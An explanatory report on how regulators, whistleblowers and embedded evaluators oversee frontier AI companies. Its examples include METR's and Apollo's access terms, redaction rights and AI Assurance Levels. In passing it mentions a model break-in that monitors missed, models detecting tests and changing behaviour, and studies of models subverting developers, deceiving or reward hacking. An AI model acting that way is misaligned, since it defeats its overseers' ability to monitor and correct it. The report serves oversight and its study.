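Reporting deadlines don't help much with a delay like this. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one occurred. A company that has seen odd traffic but has not worked out what it means can reasonably say that neither period has begun. A stricter rule might start the period at the first suspicious sign, but regulators would then receive many reports about faults that turned out to be trivial.

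Two OpenAI employees had apparently seen the weakness earlier. According to a New York Times report, they warned executives months before the break-in that the company's monitoring of its newest models during tests was inadequate. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives cited the report in a letter of 29 October 2026, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. According to the letter, executives defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates.

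OpenAI has since built new monitors. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it said the monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. That is encouraging, but a replay is easier than live monitoring because the company already knows which event matters. The number of false alarms is also important, since staff who receive hundreds of warnings a day may ignore a real one.

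SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it lets them choose the method. A company with poor monitoring could therefore file very few incident reports without missing a reporting deadline, and might look safer to outsiders than a competitor that searches carefully.

### What regulators can demand

A regulator with compulsory powers can demand information that a company would prefer not to publish. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act give the European Commission such powers over developers of general-purpose models, and it has been able to use them since August 2026.

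The Commission usually starts with Article 91, which lets it request the documentation that the Act requires the developer to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand, which may settle the matter informally. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to obtain information that the panel needs for its work. Companies risk a fine if they supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

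If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. This makes it much harder for a developer to hide an unfavourable result by choosing which tests to report, but it doesn't solve the problem of models that detect a test and change their behaviour.

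To use these powers well, the AI Office needs enough skilled staff to know what to ask for, since a request for the wrong documents may bring back thousands of useless pages. The Office must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may not hear about an evaluation unless the Commission takes action afterwards.

The United States has no federal equivalent for frontier models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people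 at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC can take a company to federal court for refusing a demand for information, which gives it much more power than an outsider who can only ask. If a company told customers that a product was safe while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC has a familiar kind of case under consumer protection law. The legal basis is less clear if the company made no such promise and the danger falls mainly on people who are not its customers. The FTC also keeps most of what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn nothing from its demands for a long time, if ever.

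The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI had even less power, because as members of the minority party they could not issue a subpoena. Their October letter set out eleven groups of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. One of them, Greg Casar of Texas, had written to the company before. The lawmakers learned of the two employees' warnings from a newspaper, and according to their letter, OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar had not mentioned them.

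### Access for independent researchers

Researchers may have the skills to study an AI system but no right to its data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a right to data only from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated.

A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure and promise to publish her results free of charge. The project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, or the measures that platforms take against those risks. If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The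 platform then has 15 days to ask for a change to the order, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The coordinator makes the decision, so a platform cannot reject a project just because it expects unfavourable results.

A simpler rule covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. Researchers who meet some of the same conditions, including those at non-profit groups, can collect these data without full vetting. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X partly for obstructing this access.

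Article 40 can help researchers study AI that a designated service uses, for example to recommend videos or remove posts. It does not give them a general right to examine a developer's models, training data or incident records. A researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can usually buy an account and ask it questions, but she will not see what it told other users unless the company agrees to share those conversations.

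### Testing and reporting without permission

Buying an account and testing a product is often the easiest way to check a company's claims. But safety testing may involve trying to make a model do things that the company's terms of use forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that the threat of account suspensions and lawsuits discourages this work. They proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

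In the United States the main legal worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. But companies can still bring civil claims, and it is uncertain how far a policy written for security research protects someone testing for racial bias or harmful advice. Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections, and in 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI.

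Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A request for instructions to make a weapon looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or from someone who wants the weapon. A company that promises to tolerate research therefore needs a way to identify researchers, but if it alone decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help select the researchers.

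Journalists depend more on people who will talk to them than on access to the product. Newspapers broke several of the stories in this section, including the dismissals at OpenAI. But outsiders often cannot check reports about what happens inside a company. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety.

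The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The newspaper had reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking over the work, which seems compatible with OpenAI's description. The disagreement is partly about whether a team still exists once its duties have been divided among other teams. A reader without access to the company's staffing records can't tell whether the work has suffered.

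Disputed reports can also end up in databases that look more authoritative than a news story. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, has an AI-generated summary that presents the team's dissolution as fact. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views, but someone counting entries to measure a company's safety could easily miss both that warning and OpenAI's denial.

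### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that nobody outside would think to ask about, such as a warning that executives ignored. They may lose their jobs for it, so lawmakers try to protect them.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

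If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also issue a temporary order protecting her while the case continues. When deciding whether to issue one, it must consider the effect on colleagues who might be afraid to speak.

SB 53's weakness is its narrow definition of a covered employee. An engineer who finds a danger outside her own job may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects workers who report violations to the authorities. The California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. SB 53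 also has no protection for an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside safety group.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public if they first reported the problem through official channels and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The AI Office has its own channel for anonymous reports.

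A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how hard it can be to say who is a whistleblower. The company dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

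OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that the company did not disclose details or link the dismissals to METR. According to the House Democrats' letter, the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

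The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they exceeded the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang, whose case concerned an executive's email account, says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says that after opening a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

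The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without revealing more of what leaked, and a company that lets outside investigators in needs to control what its staff tell them. But without more detail, nobody can check OpenAI's explanation. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct as normal, and they do not discuss the disappearing messages in their letter. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

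California's whistleblower rules are poorly suited to this case. SB 53 protects disclosures to certain recipients, but METR is not one of them, and the researchers mostly don't claim to have been exposing wrongdoing. They say they were doing their ordinary work, which involved talking to outsiders. An employee in that position needs to know in advance what she may share, and a right to sue for retaliation afterwards is a poor substitute.

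The effect on colleagues may matter more than the three cases. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct considered normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at the company must guess what is allowed. Even if OpenAI was justified, staff who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say as little as possible to outside evaluators. The letter asks OpenAI to keep its September promise to give such evaluators continuing access, and to state clearly how employees may work with them.

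## How outside evaluators examine AI companies from within

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. This is the promise that Korbak and colleagues wanted OpenAI to keep. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already made the same commitment for his company, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In October Anthropic let in a team from METR. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. Their staff are called embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to information it does not publish.

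Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it. The danger also depends on how well staff monitor the model and what they do when it misbehaves, which testing the model alone cannot show. Apollo Research has an interest in wider access, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

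Companies have their own reasons to agree to outside evaluation. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that material and publish their conclusions. The value of those conclusions depends partly on the terms under which the evaluators work.

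### From scope to publication

In a typical audit, the evaluator and the company agree on a scope, and the company grants access. The evaluator gathers evidence and reaches a finding, the company asks for redactions, and the evaluator publishes. The company has some influence at every stage. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of one such project, a six-week pilot beginning in early December 2026.

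Transluce and OpenAI agreed that the pilot would cover OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task properly). Transluce can therefore judge the quality of those tests, but not whether OpenAI protects its models from theft. A reader who hears only that an independent body assessed OpenAI may assume that the assessment covered both. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this mistake an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole organisation after examining only one component.

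A company can also narrow the scope after work has begun. During METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question.

OpenAI also controls access. It must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It can also read selected tests, a large number of transcripts, and written arguments that particular systems are safe. Transluce can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether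 to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected Transluce's conclusions, so refusing at least does some harm to OpenAI's reputation.

The evaluator has more freedom when gathering evidence, but much of that evidence still comes from the company. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. An evaluator working this way can notice that a company has misread its results, but is much less likely to notice that the results themselves are wrong.

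Evaluators can fill some of the gaps by talking to staff, but they may not be free to use what they hear. Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from employees' careless or mistaken remarks, but it can also keep an engineer's account of a problem from the public if her managers decline to confirm it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

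The evaluator decides on the finding, usually after the company has commented on a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, and METR then approved the final text. In an earlier review, by contrast, Anthropic proposed changes to the risk report that METR was reviewing, and METR (2026) then published both its original review and an updated one, recommending that readers refer to the original. Readers can compare the two to see how the company's response affected METR's opinion.

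A redaction right is a company's contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. OpenAI will receive Transluce's report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can also go to the committee directly. Redaction rights have a legitimate purpose, because competitors or attackers could misuse some of what an evaluator learns. But almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company with this right could remove most of the evidence without breaking the agreement.

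Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This useful limit is clear enough when a company wants to delete a conclusion, but harder to apply to a graph that reveals both a safety failure and a training method.

Transluce has editorial control over what remains, except that it may not publish results about internal-only models. Its staff will be able to study at least one such model, but the public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released. The public reports that California's SB 53 requires have the same gap. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers, the Safety and Security Committee would get the full finding and could press OpenAI to act, but the public might not learn about it.

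Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators do the same, readers will more easily tell an audit with broad access from one in which the company chose every document. However, AEF-1 cannot force a company to grant better conditions.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

The table compares the main terms of the five arrangements. A dash marks a point that the table leaves open.

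| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Payment | Redaction | Publication | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Continuing | None for the November assessment; free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | — |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems; some staff | Four months, for six people | — | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
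| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | — | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR publishes; OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; selected tests; transcripts | Six weeks | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's safety committee |
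| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | — | — | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other outside evaluators, which include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has Anthropic equipment and a workspace. Anthropic compares the team's members to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks.

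At OpenAI, METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Studying one run closely might uncover more than a brief look at ten systems would, but it could miss a problem in a different run.

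Apollo's project is the closest to a strict audit, which checks stated claims. It will assess whether training gave the model an incentive to subvert its developers, whether demanding tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire's project is the furthest from an audit because its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety, not to tell outsiders whether to trust the models. That may well be valuable to OpenAI, but Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work.

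OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but says it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce describes its own pilot as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access.

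### AI Assurance Levels

A six-week review and a year-long investigation might both report no serious problems, although the investigation deserves more confidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make such differences clear. The levels describe how much an audit has established and how much it takes on trust. A company at AAL-4 is not necessarily safer than one at AAL-1, because a thorough audit can find that a company is dangerous. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would have more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals.

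At AAL-1, the auditor sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company provides, and its conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at this level. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotaging important work. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument, along with other material. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

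AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to examine training processes, governance records and computing budgets, and to interview staff, depending on the audit. An auditor can then compare these sources. For example, if managers say a safety team can delay a release, the auditor can look for a release the team delayed. The auditor must still trust that the company has not hidden or forged important records.

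At the two highest levels, auditors assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Suppose a company says a model had no internet access during a test. An auditor might accept the statement, ask to see the network logs, or verify that the logs are complete and genuine. The last is much harder because the company owns the machines that produced the logs.

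Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI because it is the highest level that current practice has reached, though it would still be a big improvement for most developers. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only ordinary user access, and their assessments were one-off. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, whose models have the newest and least understood capabilities. Higher levels also require more resources, so applying them everywhere would waste scarce auditors on systems that pose less risk.

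The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A 2026 pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, shows some of the technical difficulty. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google and the auditing organisation AVERI used a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that runs a test only after both sides approve it. The parties also agree in advance who will receive the result. This arrangement lets an auditor test a model without taking a copy of it.

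The auditor could not inspect all the code, because replacing Google's proprietary parts with open ones would have been too much work. Nobody outside Google could fully reproduce the software that ran the enclave. Google's services also signed and verified the record showing that the enclave was running properly, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was examining. The additional computing cost was under 5 percent, which suggests that expense is not the main obstacle.

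Even a rigorous audit can soon go out of date when companies change their models and software every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when any of them stops being true. As long as the company lets them stay, embedded evaluators are well placed to notice when that happens.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to notice and fix problems.

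The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny, the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

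METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement uses an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR said may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

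METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and describe that evidence in general terms. METR said the things it could not discuss included important measurements, estimates of improvements in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

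Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close to doubling the company thought it was. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

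METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed the same risk report's section on misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the private version of the report, without the new access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".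 Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. It removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. The contract alone was therefore a poor guide to how much readers would see. The subject probably mattered more, since details of how a company speeds up its research are very valuable to competitors.

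### What a reader can conclude from withheld evidence

If an evaluator does not show its evidence, others have to trust both its honesty and its judgement. Cotra, who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of having to trust the evaluators' judgement.

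The November assessment required that second kind of trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another team might have read it differently. If METR had only been checking a simple fact, such as the date on a document, the redactions would have mattered much less.

What METR published still partly supports some of the findings. The benchmark figures support the claim that progress has sped up, although the range of 1.1 to 2.9 leaves the size of the speedup very uncertain. Readers have less evidence about why progress sped up and whether it will continue, because the withheld material on algorithms, bottlenecks and forecasts seems to bear mainly on those questions. Readers can reasonably be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but treat the 80 percent figure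 as an informed guess.

Readers can also consider how often an evaluator disagrees with the companies it examines. If a safety claim seems equally likely to be true or false, approval from an evaluator that endorses every claim leaves the chance that it is true at 50 percent. Approval from an evaluator that endorses nine in ten true claims but only three in ten false ones raises that chance to 75 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a real evaluator whose evidence is secret.

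METR's record is mostly encouraging in this respect. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found serious problems with a staff survey that the company used as evidence that its models posed very little risk of automating research. The sample was too small, the wording was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. However, in all three reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports described here, METR accepted the company's basic conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time, but these reviews don't show how METR would handle a case in which it thought the company was badly wrong.

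Readers can learn something from whether an evaluator is able to say that redactions removed nothing important. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the text noted it. Readers who know METR can make such a statement have good reason to notice when it cannot, as in November. Without the right to make these statements, an evaluator could publish two reports that looked equally complete even though one had lost most of its evidence to redactions.

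Cotra argues more broadly that secrecy slows the science. Without published details, other companies can't copy a safety practice, outside scientists can't challenge the reasoning, and nobody can easily tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also doubts there is much to audit yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She would rather evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on auditors who review confidential material on the public's behalf. The two approaches can work together, but they conflict when a company will show evidence only to someone who promises not to publish it.

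### Independence, staffing and authority

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. The essay appeared in September, shortly after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the rules for accountants. One member of METR's team for the November assessment had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but the field is so small that evaluators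 may often go on to work for the companies they examine.

METR defends its independence mainly by saying that it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it did accept free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Not being paid removes the most obvious pressure to please a client. But an embedded evaluator also needs access, which only the company can grant. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The larger question of who should pay and accredit auditors also arises for audits required by law.

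The complaint about staffing is easier to address, at least in principle. Six people cannot follow everything that happens inside a frontier AI company, and the November assessment used the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff. It still produced a detailed answer to one question, so a small team can be useful if its scope is narrow, but no one should expect it to notice every problem it wasn't asked about. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

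Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, within the terms of their agreement. METR also cannot stop a model or delay its release. The terms announced in October answer part of the objection, since Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but it kept the power to end METR's access.

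Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on the assessors' limited access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule may deter employees from raising complaints about their managers, especially after the dismissals a few weeks earlier.

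OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can ask the company for formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was providing deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true, but access to tools and models doesn't address Von Arx's concern. Interviews and everyday messages can reveal what an evaluator has failed to ask about, which is hard to find in documents the company selected in advance.

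Evaluators mostly agree that their terms have limits, and say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain those limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Explaining the limits makes it harder for a company to use an evaluator's name as a general endorsement, but only if readers look at the conditions as well as the conclusion. News reports tend to leave the conditions out.

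The best argument for accepting such terms is that no law yet obliges the companies to give these organisations employee-like access. If METR had refused to work under Anthropic's redaction right, the public would have had only the August statement that research was not yet twice as fast, and would not have known that the company's private estimate was so close to two. The argument weakens if legislators conclude from voluntary access that they need not require more, which is one reason Gyges suspects the arrangement could help companies evade oversight.

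## Audits required by law, and who checks the auditors

A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can also stop giving them access. A law can prevent this by requiring audits, but lawmakers must then decide who needs an audit, what standard the auditor applies, who hires the auditor and who sees the result. New York City and the European Union have answered these questions differently.

### New York City's hiring law

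In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use software to score, rank or sort candidates for a job or promotion. It applies when the software's output decides the matter, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human's conclusion. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

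Most employers lease these tools from vendors, but the duty falls on the employer. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The employer and its auditor therefore usually lack direct access to the model and its training data. The rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

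The rules require the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get its impact ratio.

Suppose a tool screens 300 men and 200 women and advances 120 of the men and 68 of the women. The selection rates are 40 percent and 34 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 34/40, or 0.85. If the tool had advanced only 60 women, their rate would have been 30 percent and their ratio 0.75.

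US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that published a ratio of 0.2 would comply with it, though it might then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a large gap if an employer interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, because two groups with equal shares above the median could have very different shares in the top 5 percent.

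Missing data can also change the result. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 68 out of 250, or 27.2 percent, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.68. If the tool advanced all 50 instead, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

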